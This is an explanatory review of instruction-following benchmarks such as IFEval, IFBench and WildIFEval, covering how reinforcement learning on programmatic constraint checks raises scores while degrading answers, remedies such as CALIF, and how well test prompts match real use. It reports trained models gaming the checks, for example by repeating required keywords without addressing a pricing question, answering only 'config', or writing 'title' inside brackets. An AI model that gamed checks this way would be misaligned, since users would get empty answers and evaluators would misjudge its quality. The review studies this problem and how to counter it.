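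| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training with the mixed reward | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

IF-RLVR made the model better at meeting unfamiliar constraints, since its IFBench score rose by 19 points without training on that benchmark's constraint types. But the model lost more than a third of its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses to ordinary requests. Its scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it had mostly kept its knowledge but become worse at writing answers that win these comparisons.

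In one extreme case, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model kept repeating the required words in bold and never addressed the pricing problem.

The mixed reward stays at zero if a response meets no constraints. Otherwise, the response gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above a threshold, which is roughly that model's average score, and loses 0.5 if not. Training with this reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval, but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Training length may explain some of the difference, because the researchers tested the mixed run after only 1,100 steps.

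### The same pattern in other models

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with five model settings: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with reasoning on and off, and the same intermediate version of Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 of Pyatkin's training prompts, each with one to five constraints. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell in all five settings and averaged 2.96 after training, down from 4.51.

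Quality dropped even on prompts where the model didn't have to give anything up to meet a constraint. The drop was 2.05 points on prompts that the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, and 1.26 on prompts that it had passed both times. For example, one task was to explain what a piece of code does without using any word more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check, and got 7 out of 10 for quality. After IF-RLVR, the model's whole answer was "config", which also passed but got 1.

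A judge biased toward long responses would exaggerate this decline, because the trained models wrote much less. But the trained models also did badly on a broader range of instructions. Yoon and colleagues tested them on three benchmarks that grade responses against lists of criteria (AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench), and the trained model beat the original on only 14 of 45 measures (nine for each of the five settings).

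Four of those 14 were on ComplexBench's measure of format, which is closest to the training constraints. None were on its measure of whether an answer is useful and factual, which fell in every setting, by up to ten points. Nine of the 14 came from the two settings with reasoning on, so reasoning seems to have reduced the damage.

A separate team, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), saw the same shift towards very short answers in *LIFT* when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on Pyatkin's data. The median response fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By step 180, some responses contained little more than the required words. The model's IFBench score rose by 16 points, from 27% to 43%, but its scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points. Those declines are small enough to be chance, but if the model's underlying skill at following instructions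 had improved, a 16-point gain on IFBench should have come with some improvement on the other two tests.

None of these three teams had people compare answers from before and after training, so the evidence that quality fell comes from judge models. People could disagree with the judge models' ratings of terse but adequate answers, though they would hardly disagree about "config".

### Rewards that also count the answer

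The damage depends on whether an empty response can earn the reward, so training on constraints doesn't always cause it. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on constraint tasks built by experts raised scores on IFBench by 4.5 points, AdvancedIF by 7.7 and MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, by 8.3.

One solution is to reward the content of the answer as well as its formatting. Goldstein and colleagues built training tasks in which the model drafts a document from an outline, and a judge model checks whether each section covers specified points. Most of the reward depends on this content, so a document that only gets the formatting right earns almost nothing. The model didn't collapse into short answers. Its score rose by 39.9 points on the team's own benchmark, but only by about one point or less on IFEval, IFBench, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench.

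In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained models using a program to check length, format and keywords and a reasoning model to check style and content. This raised an earlier version of Tülu 3 8B from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2. With the program alone, its IFEval score reached only 74.7%. The AlpacaEval gain looks like the opposite of Pyatkin's result, but the starting points were very different. Peng's model had not yet had any preference training, so its AlpacaEval score had little room to fall and plenty of room to rise. A second model, which started higher on AlpacaEval, slipped from 16.6% to 15.5%.

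A third approach is to test separately whether the response does what the user wanted. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that asks for a blog title in double angle brackets. A model can pass the check by writing the word "title" in the brackets instead of an actual title. They had a judge model decide whether each response fulfilled the user's intent, and gave no reward if it didn't.

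To test this, they wrote trap prompts that make such shortcuts easy to recognise, and kept them out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid the traps. The intent check cut the share of trap prompts on which the model took a shortcut by about half, from 14.53% to 7.60%.

### CALIF and its three regions

Judge models and reward models make training slower and more expensive. Yoon and colleagues designed a cheaper method, CALIF, which uses the original model to estimate the missing term, P(*y* | *x*). Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The researchers then calculate the average log-probability per token that the original model assigns to each response, given only the request. This average is closer to zero for more predictable text.

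The first response sets a lower bound and the second an upper bound. During training, the reward for a new response depends on where its likelihood falls:

| Likelihood given the request alone | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Below the lower bound | *R*, the share of constraints met |
| Between the bounds | *R* + 0.1, if the response meets at least one constraint |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

(If the lower bound turns out to be above the upper one, no response gets the bonus.)

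For the tenant's request, the good 85-word email would probably fall between the bounds and get a reward of 1.1, while "3 March!" would fall far below them and get 1. The 0.1 difference matters because training depends on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. If half the responses are good emails and half are "3 March!", the plain reward gives all of them 1, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With CALIF, the good emails score above average and the empty ones below. The usual version of the training algorithm also divides these differences from the average by their standard deviation, so even a small gap affects training.

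Results for Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning off show why both bounds are necessary.

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| IF-RLVR plus a bonus that rises with likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
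| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, "3 March!" would get the same bonus as the good email, and the model would go back to writing very short answers. The upper bound keeps the model from getting the bonus with text that is too predictable. Rewarding likelihood directly makes excessive predictability a much worse problem. The model's responses became more than three times as long and full of repeated phrases, because a phrase is very easy to predict once it has appeared several times.

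Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and kept response quality about the same, at 4.59. The trained models scored higher than the originals on 40 of the 45 rubric measures. Three of the five shortfalls were on the measure of usefulness and factual accuracy, though each was under one point. CALIF's gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of IF-RLVR's.

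CALIF also assumes that the original model answers the request well. A fluent but wrong answer could easily fall between the bounds. CALIF therefore makes it harder for a model to skip the answer, but it doesn't test whether the answer is correct.

Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which did not work as well. They strengthened the penalty that reinforcement learning often includes for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was strong enough to restore the original quality, constraint satisfaction rose by less than one point.

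### Which released models had this training?

Several developers have published details showing that they train on these checks. NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a short training run (fewer than 120 steps) on prompts with one to ten instructions, using a program similar to IFEval's to check the responses. For the models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the company used a much larger set of constraints, including those in the training data that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench.

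NVIDIA had the same problem as the academic teams. In early experiments for Nemotron-Cascade, using only the checking program as the reward lowered scores on Arena-Hard, the judge-model benchmark that tracks Arena votes. The developers note that a badly written summary gets full marks for staying under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, they switched to a combined reward. A response that breaks any constraint gets 0, and one that meets them all gets 1 plus a value between 0 and 1 that rises with a reward model's score. IFEval and IFBench scores then improved significantly, with a small loss on Arena-Hard.

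For models that can switch reasoning on and off, they turned reasoning off when training on constraints because they suspected that a reasoning model would be more likely to exploit the checks. Yoon's results suggest the opposite for small Qwen3 models, so the effect of reasoning probably depends on the model and the training setup.

Training for preference can also make models worse at satisfying constraints. Before the constraint stage, NVIDIA trained three Nemotron-Cascade models on a reward model's scores alone. Their Arena-Hard scores rose by 18 to 20 points, while their IFEval scores fell by 12 to 21. *Llama-Nemotron* describes a milder case, in which preference training improved every benchmark the developers used except IFEval.

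The Allen Institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) provides the most detailed public record, because the institute released its models at each stage of training. The final stage mixed constraint prompts with mathematics, coding and general chat. On a constraint prompt, a response earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. On most chat prompts, a judge model scored the answer. These are the scores before and after that stage:

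| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 75.9 → 88.2 | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 82.0 → 85.6 | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.3 → 88.8 | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

Mixing the tasks seems to have helped the Think model. When the developers trained an earlier version on IFEval-style prompts alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, and the mixture prevented this. But a good AlpacaEval score doesn't show that the model still answers well when a prompt contains constraints. Yoon and colleagues used IFBench prompts to compare three pairs of Olmo 3 models from before and after the final training stage. In every pair, the later model met more constraints and gave lower-quality answers.

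The reward could explain this, since the judge model scored chat responses while responses to constraint prompts were still rewarded only for passing the checks. The comparison can't prove it, because the final stage also included mathematics and coding. In the table, the 32B model lost the most on AlpacaEval but gained only a few points on the two constraint benchmarks, so something other than constraint training may have caused much of its loss.

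Yoon and colleagues report that newer models such as DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were trained with reinforcement learning for instruction following, and that such models tend to satisfy constraints well but give low-quality responses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training rewards in comparable detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model's score comes from training on similar checks, or whether the reward also covered the quality of the answer.

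### Why training on a benchmark weakens its predictions

A correlation between scores and votes describes the models that researchers tested, which developers built with the methods of the time. IFEval could predict votes partly because a model that kept to a word limit usually also understood the request and wrote well. IF-RLVR can raise the score without improving those other abilities, which makes the score a weaker indicator of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

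Predicting user preferences from IFEval alone can produce large errors, as Tülu 3 8B shows. After IF-RLVR, the model scored 92.2 on IFEval but had lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score. Its IFEval score equaled that of Llama 3.3 70B, the highest among the 23 models that Liu and colleagues compared with Arena votes, though the two teams may have calculated the score differently. A prediction from IFEval alone would therefore place this small model at the top of that group.

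In a more extreme case, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B model on constraints without first teaching it to hold a conversation. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, where GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, but only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Its AlpacaEval score was low mostly because it had no chat training, but someone who saw only the IFBench result would have expected a leading model.

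The effect on a whole leaderboard depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose half of a group of models gain the same number of points from training on the checks, the gains have nothing to do with how good the models are, and votes stay the same. If *r* is the original correlation, *s* the standard deviation of the original scores and *g* the standard deviation of the gains, the new correlation should be about

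*r*′ = *r* × *s* ÷ √(*s*² + *g*²)

If the gain is six points, *g* is 3. Across Liu's 23 models, *s* is 10.7, and the correlation would fall only from 0.90 to 0.87. Among the ten models that voters ranked highest, *s* is only 2.8, and the correlation would fall from an already weak 0.41 to 0.28. It would fall further if the training also made people like the models less. So training on the checks weakens predictions most for strong models with similar scores, which buyers usually compare.

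Liu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between IFEval scores and votes across a wide range of models, using a leaderboard from April 2025. By then, Pyatkin and colleagues note, many developers were describing in their technical reports how they trained for instruction following, most often on synthetic examples. NVIDIA had built some of its examples from IFEval's own constraint types. So targeted training had not made the benchmark useless for telling weak models from strong ones.

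IFBench avoided the problem at first because its constraints were new, but many developers now train on similar ones. In these experiments, expert-built training raised the IFBench score by 4.5 points and also raised scores on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge. Another kind of training raised the IFBench score by 16 points but left the model writing 28-word answers. If two developers each announce a higher IFBench score, the larger gain could easily come from the second kind of training.

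## Do the test instructions resemble what users write?

IFEval and IFBench cover only a small part of what people ask of chatbots. They mostly test length, format and exact wording, whereas the most common constraints in real prompts concern what a response should say, and others concern its tone or audience. Models that do well on these artificial constraints usually do well on natural ones too, at least when the comparison includes both weak and strong models. There is much less evidence that this holds among strong models alone.

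### Two prompts

One IFEval prompt, reproduced in the dataset *IFEval labeled*, asks for a résumé for a man called Matthias Algiers. The model must highlight his key abilities in capital letters, using fewer than ten all-capital words. It must also wrap the entire response in double quotation marks, which few job applicants would want.

A real user of Chatbot Arena wrote a very different prompt, asking the model to act as a yoga coach whose student has made three mistakes in a pose. The coach should point out only those mistakes, explain how to improve, sound professional and encouraging, and speak directly to the student.

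| Prompt | Constraint | Can a short program check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé | Fewer than ten words in capitals | Yes |
| Résumé | Quotation marks around the response | Yes |
| Résumé | Capitals highlight key abilities | No |
| Yoga | Act as a coach | No |
| Yoga | Mention the three mistakes | Roughly, by searching for words like "spine" |
| Yoga | Mention no other mistakes | No |
| Yoga | Sound professional and encouraging | No |
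| Yoga | Speak directly to the student | Roughly, by searching for "you" |

IFEval gives the résumé full marks if it passes the first two checks, even if the words in capitals are "THE" and "AND".

### Constraints in real conversations

The yoga prompt comes from *WildIFEval*, a benchmark by Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025). They took the first message from each of a million LMSYS conversations and removed messages that involved code, contained toxic language or were not in English. They then used a language model to estimate how likely each remaining message was to set constraints on a piece of writing, and kept the 10% with the highest estimates. Another model split each message into separate constraints.

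The first version has 11,813 prompts with an average of 3.25 constraints each. IFEval's prompts have fewer constraints. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% have one, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three.

Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight categories:

| Category | Example | Can a short program check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include or avoid | Mention the puppy's black spots | Only for exact words |
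| Focus or emphasis | Concentrate on a policy's economic effects | No |
| Style and tone | Keep the tone informal | No |
| Persona and role | Act as a yoga coach | No |
| Quality | Make sure the answer isn't biased | No |
| Editing | Change 75% of the words in a text | Sometimes |
| Format and structure | Present the data in a table | Usually |
| Length | Make the poem 16 lines long | Yes |

The two most common categories, "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", both concern content. IFEval tests a little of the first, because its instructions can require or forbid particular words, but it does not test the second.

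IFBench takes most of its requests from real conversations, but many of its constraints would be unusual in those conversations. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) lists a word-count range among the constraints, which users do ask for. It also lists making every *n*th word Japanese, writing a paragraph whose words use only one type of vowel, and writing three sentences with the same number of characters and no words in common.

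Real users sometimes give equally odd instructions. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted constraints from the same million conversations for *SEQUOR* and found users who had asked for no pronouns or for deliberate grammar mistakes. So a strange constraint isn't necessarily unrealistic, but some kinds are far more common in the benchmarks than in people's prompts.

WildIFEval doesn't fully represent everyday use either. Lior and colleagues kept only the prompts most likely to contain constraints, which probably raised the average number per prompt. It also means their data can't be used to measure how often people set constraints at all. The conversations date from April to August 2023, when many people were still trying chatbots out. Some of the most complicated prompts were attempts to trick a model into saying things it shouldn't.

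### How models score on real constraints

Lior and colleagues tested 14 models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They used a judge model to check whether each response met each constraint, and scored each prompt by the share of constraints met. The best models averaged 0.65, those with eight or nine billion parameters about 0.5, and those with two or three billion about 0.4. Scores fell as the number of constraints rose.

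All the models did much worse on length constraints, which are easy for a program to check but hard for a language model to judge. Lior and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have miscounted, and people who checked 20 of its decisions agreed with only 15. If a model scores 90% on IFEval and 0.65 on WildIFEval, some of the gap comes from harder constraints and some from the judge's mistakes, so the lower score doesn't mean that the model fails a third of real constraints.

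### What people use chatbots for

How much the mismatch matters depends on who writes the prompts. Companies often use language models inside other software, where format is important. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) studied requests at T-Tech, a company that tests its models mainly in Russian. Its adapted model handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. About 63% of the traffic involves sorting text into categories or extracting information from it. Most requests are templates that software fills in, so a developer writes the instructions once and the software sends them many times.

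Errors in instruction following and formatting caused 37.9% of the failures in that traffic. A test of whether a model follows a format is much closer to this work than to the yoga prompt.

People who type into a chatbot themselves use it for a wider range of things. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, work-related conversations leaned heavily towards writing. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracked people's use over time and found that they began with a few kinds of task and gradually added more sensitive topics, including health and mental health. Someone who asks about chest pain needs to know whether to call an ambulance and is unlikely to set a word limit.

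Many people also work out what they want during the conversation. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), tutoring and health conversations averaged 3.13 turns and personal writing 2.57, while translation averaged 1.35. The longer conversations tended to be on topics where people clarify or refine their requests. Some constraints therefore appear only after the first response, and a benchmark of single prompts can't include them.

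### What a program cannot check

Tone is hard to reduce to a rule. A program can search the tenant's email for "please" and "thank you", but a hostile email can contain both. It is also hard to write a rule for whether a text suits its audience. In one *WildIFEval* example, the user asks for a 100-word summary of computer science for high school students. A program can count the words and measure sentence length, but it can't check whether the explanation relies on ideas the students haven't learned.

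Judge models can assess some of these constraints, but a benchmark can use only those they judge consistently. Canaverde and colleagues kept a constraint only if three judge models agreed about it on at least 70% of the tasks. "All responses must be snarky" met this threshold, but they cite "Write a creative response" as too subjective. They built their benchmark from real conversations to make it realistic, but left out constraints on content, which were harder to extract and applied to fewer tasks. Lior and colleagues found this kind of constraint most often.

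Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge Canaverde and colleagues chose for their main tests, correctly identified 98.8% of answers written to break a constraint but only 88.3% of those written to meet one. A benchmark that used it would understate how well good models follow instructions.

Instructions that a program can't check, such as a persona, can also affect how well a model follows the ones a program can check. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* added the same IFEval-style constraints to prompts with and without a persona. The persona mainly interfered with constraints that competed with what the role led the model to write. A model's IFEval score may therefore overstate how well it follows such constraints when a user asks it to play a role, such as a yoga coach.

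Needs that users don't state are even harder to check. A tenant who asks for an email to the landlord about a repair won't write "don't invent a date for the repair" or "don't threaten to stop paying rent", but would be annoyed by an email that did either. Nobody could list all such conditions in advance, and a program can't infer them from the prompt.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues' benchmark *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests a simple version of this problem. One question describes two workshops that assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day and asks for their total over 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The user hasn't asked the model to check the options, but clearly needs to know that they are all wrong.

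| Model | Flawed questions handled correctly (English) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 5.9% |

With only 45 such questions in English, the standard error is about seven points for a score near 60%, so the first two models may be equally good. The other two are clearly worse. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but IFEval would not have shown the difference.

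### Ten versions of one prompt

Even when a benchmark tests the right constraint, users may phrase it differently. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built IFEval++ to find out how much this matters. They had a language model write nine variations of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each kind below.

| Version | Example |
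| --- | --- |
| Original | Write a blog post on sleeping well, with at least 400 words |
| Reworded | Write a blog-style article on the best ways to sleep well; it should be at least 400 words long |
| Changed constraint or task | Write a blog post on sleeping well, with around 450 words |
| Extra constraint | Write the original post in plain text, with a blank line between paragraphs |

Only the reworded prompts keep exactly the same meaning. Changing a constraint alters the request slightly, and the grading program uses the new number. Extra constraints are compatible with the original ones and don't count towards the score. When a constraint had nothing to adjust, such as a requirement to answer in JSON, the researchers changed the task instead.

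GPT-5-mini compared each new prompt with the grading code and discarded any that no longer matched. In a test on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997.

Their measure, reliable@*k*, gives credit only if a model passes all *k* versions of a prompt. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the model passes version *j* and 0 when it fails, then for each group of versions

reliable@*k* = 1 if *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>k</sub> = *k*, and 0 otherwise

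The model's overall score is the average over all groups. With *k* = 1, which uses only the original prompts, the score is ordinary prompt-level accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer five requests, worded ten ways:

| Request | Versions A passes | Versions B passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email to a landlord | 10 | 9 |
| Blog post on sleep | 10 | 9 |
| Dinner menu | 10 | 9 |
| Birthday poem | 10 | 9 |
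| Job advertisement | 5 | 9 |
| **Accuracy over all 50** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **reliable@10** | **80%** | **0%** |

The models also tie at 80% on the original prompts if the job advertisement is the only request that either fails in its original wording. But A passes every version of four requests, while B fails one version of each.

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, using strict prompt-level grading. These are some of the results:

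| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

The largest drop, 61.8%, is relative to the model's original score. In percentage points, Qwen3 0.6B lost 35.8 and GPT-5, the most reliable model, lost 17.5. Gemma 3 27B also moved up from 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10.

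Some drop is inevitable, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all ten 0.959<sup>10</sup> = 66% of the time. It actually scored 78.4%, so its failures tended to fall on the same requests.

The variations can also be harder than the originals. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the time, but it passed the original and all three versions with added constraints 86.5% of the time. Rewording alone therefore explains only part of the drop.

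A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that models are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Dong and colleagues varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3 8B fail many prompts, even though any response that fits the lower limit also fits the higher one.

How well reliable@10 reflects user experience depends on how someone uses the model. A person who writes one prompt doesn't care whether nine other wordings would have worked, and has the same average chance of success with model A or B in the example. A company that sends thousands of similar prompts may prefer A, because the company can find the one request that often fails and handle it another way. IFEval++ also shares IFEval's main weakness, since it doesn't check whether a response does the task.

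### Instructions that go against training

*Inverse IFEval* tests whether models can follow instructions that conflict with habits they learned in training. Developers usually train models on tidy examples, with correct answers, clear lists and well-commented code. The benchmark's 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, include requests such as these:

- Give ten pieces of fitness advice without using paragraphs, numbers or bullet points.
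- Answer ten easy questions, but get only five of them right.
- Write three sentences with one, two and three typos.
- Write code without any comments.

Judge models grade the responses. OpenAI's o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2%, while the version that answers directly scored 40.3%.

The ranking differs from IFEval's mainly because models that answer without reasoning do much worse. For example, Qwen3-235B without reasoning fell from 5th on IFEval to 15th. But o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were near the top on both benchmarks.

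Some of these instructions are ordinary. Someone pasting advice into a text message may not want bullet points, and the constraints in *SEQUOR* show that people ask for grammar mistakes. Requests for a fixed number of wrong answers are probably much rarer. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on those in English, which would matter to people writing quizzes but to few other users.

### Can artificial constraints measure a general skill?

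Zhang, Lei and colleagues don't claim that their instructions are useful in practice, but compare them to IQ test puzzles, which can measure intelligence even though people rarely meet them in daily life. The same defence could apply to IFEval and IFBench. A model has to track several requirements while it writes if it is to count words, avoid commas and put a phrase at the end, and it has to do the same for the yoga prompt.

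The comparison also suggests what evidence to look for. Psychologists value IQ tests because the scores correlate with outcomes such as school grades, so artificial constraints should at least rank models as natural ones do. Across the models in a later version of *WildIFEval*, they mostly did. Lior and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare their ranking with those of five existing benchmarks:

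| Benchmark | What it tests | Tau with WildIFEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.96 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.93 |
| IFEval | Artificial constraints | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 0.87 |
| ARC-C | School science | 0.82 |

A tau of 0.90 means that IFEval and WildIFEval rank about 95% of model pairs in the same order. But MMLU, which has no writing constraints, correlated with WildIFEval at least as strongly. With 14 models, the gap between 0.90 and 0.96 is only about three pairs. The models ranged from tiny to very large, so general capability could explain all five correlations, as it could for the correlation between IFEval and Arena votes.

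Llama 3.3 70B beat the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on WildIFEval and, in Liu and colleagues' data, on IFEval, but Arena voters ranked the larger model higher. Both benchmarks may have measured a skill at meeting constraints that mattered less to voters. One pair of models is weak evidence, though, and Lior and colleagues found that model rankings vary with the type of constraint.

Training experiments are a more direct test, because a general skill should carry over from artificial constraints to other instructions. Pyatkin and colleagues' gains carried over to unfamiliar artificial constraints, but Goldstein and colleagues saw no improvement on two broader tests of instruction following.

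Tsymboi and colleagues ran a similar experiment with requests from a real company. They trained one copy of a model on constraints and another on general tasks. They then tested both on Russian versions of IFEval and Arena-Hard, and on a benchmark built from T-Tech's traffic.

| Version | Russian IFEval | Russian Arena-Hard | T-Tech's own requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.7% | 92.5 | 66.0 |
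| Trained on constraints | 82.7% | 94.9 | 64.3 |
| Trained on general tasks | 77.3% | 95.3 | 70.7 |

Training on constraints helped with one set of realistic prompts and slightly hurt with the other. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, and the reward for constraints included a penalty for low-quality answers, so the result may not apply to training without one. Tsymboi and colleagues later merged these two versions with a third, trained to use software tools, and the combined model did well on both constraints and the company's requests. But among the three versions in the table, the one with the highest IFEval score did worst on T-Tech's own requests.

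## Do the scores hold in long conversations and agent work?

A model's score on short, single prompts overstates how often it will do everything a user asks in a long conversation or an agent task. Each added constraint is another chance to fail, and an agent can finish a job while ignoring instructions about how to do it. Models' rankings seem to change less than their scores, at least when the comparison includes both weak and strong models.

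### The arithmetic of many constraints

Suppose a model meets any single constraint with probability *p*, and failing one constraint makes it no more or less likely to fail another. The chance that it meets all *n* constraints is then

P(all met) = *p*<sup>n</sup>

For a model that meets each constraint 95% of the time, this gives:

| Constraints | Calculation | Chance of meeting them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
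| 1 | 0.95 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 0.95<sup>5</sup> | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.95<sup>10</sup> | 59.9% |

The formula assumes that failures are unrelated and that *p* stays the same as constraints are added. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave each of 216 tasks from IFEval between one and ten compatible constraints and checked the responses with a program. Because the tasks stayed the same, any decline had to come from the constraints.

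For six models, researchers multiplied the success rates of the individual constraints and compared the product with how often the model met all of them. They did this once with success rates from prompts that contained each constraint alone, and once with rates from prompts that contained all the constraints together.

| Success rates used | Average error, 5 constraints | Average error, 10 constraints |
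| --- | --- | --- |
| Each constraint on its own | 21 points | 34 points |
| Each constraint alongside the others | 4 points | 2 points |

The small errors in the second row mean that failures were close to unrelated, so multiplying works well there. The large errors in the first row mean that *p* fell when models had to meet other constraints as well. A small drop in *p* can produce a large error. If *p* is 95% for a constraint on its own, the formula predicts 59.9% for ten. A true figure 34 points lower, about 26%, would require *p* to fall only to 87%.

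Compliance fell far more for some constraints than for others. In a companion test on Python programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under a maximum length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. The programs passed their functional tests about as often in both cases, so a benchmark that only ran the code would not have shown the change.

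IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints, so its scores are a poor basis for predicting how well a model follows ten. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts success from the number of constraints alone. Its prediction for ten constraints was off by an average of 3 points when they fitted it to prompts with up to nine, and by 15 when they used only prompts with up to five. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones probably lose less accuracy as constraints are added.

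Scoring with a judge model can hide the decline. On prompts with five constraints, GPT-4o judged that 81.5% of responses met all of them, while the program found that 57.4% did.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

People often add requirements during real conversations, and *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation. The researchers took requests from existing datasets and removed their constraints. A language model playing the user planned a conversation of four to ten turns around each request, and the researchers added one to three IFBench constraints to the user's messages. A strong model, usually GPT-5.4, wrote the assistant's replies.

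The model under test reads this conversation and writes only the final reply, which must meet every constraint from every turn. The researchers kept a task only if the strong model could pass it within eight attempts. This left 2,243 program-graded tasks, and they cut these to 1,245, mainly to balance constraint types and conversation lengths.

Another 1,471 tasks cover conditions such as keeping a persona or staying within a topic. Each has a rubric, and the rubrics average 6.8 criteria. Programs check some criteria, and three judge models grade the rest. A response passes only if it meets every criterion.

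| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | All program-graded tasks | Rubric tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 12.1% | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
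| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5% | 11.2% | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 11.2% | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 27.2% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 7.0% | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 8.4% | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |

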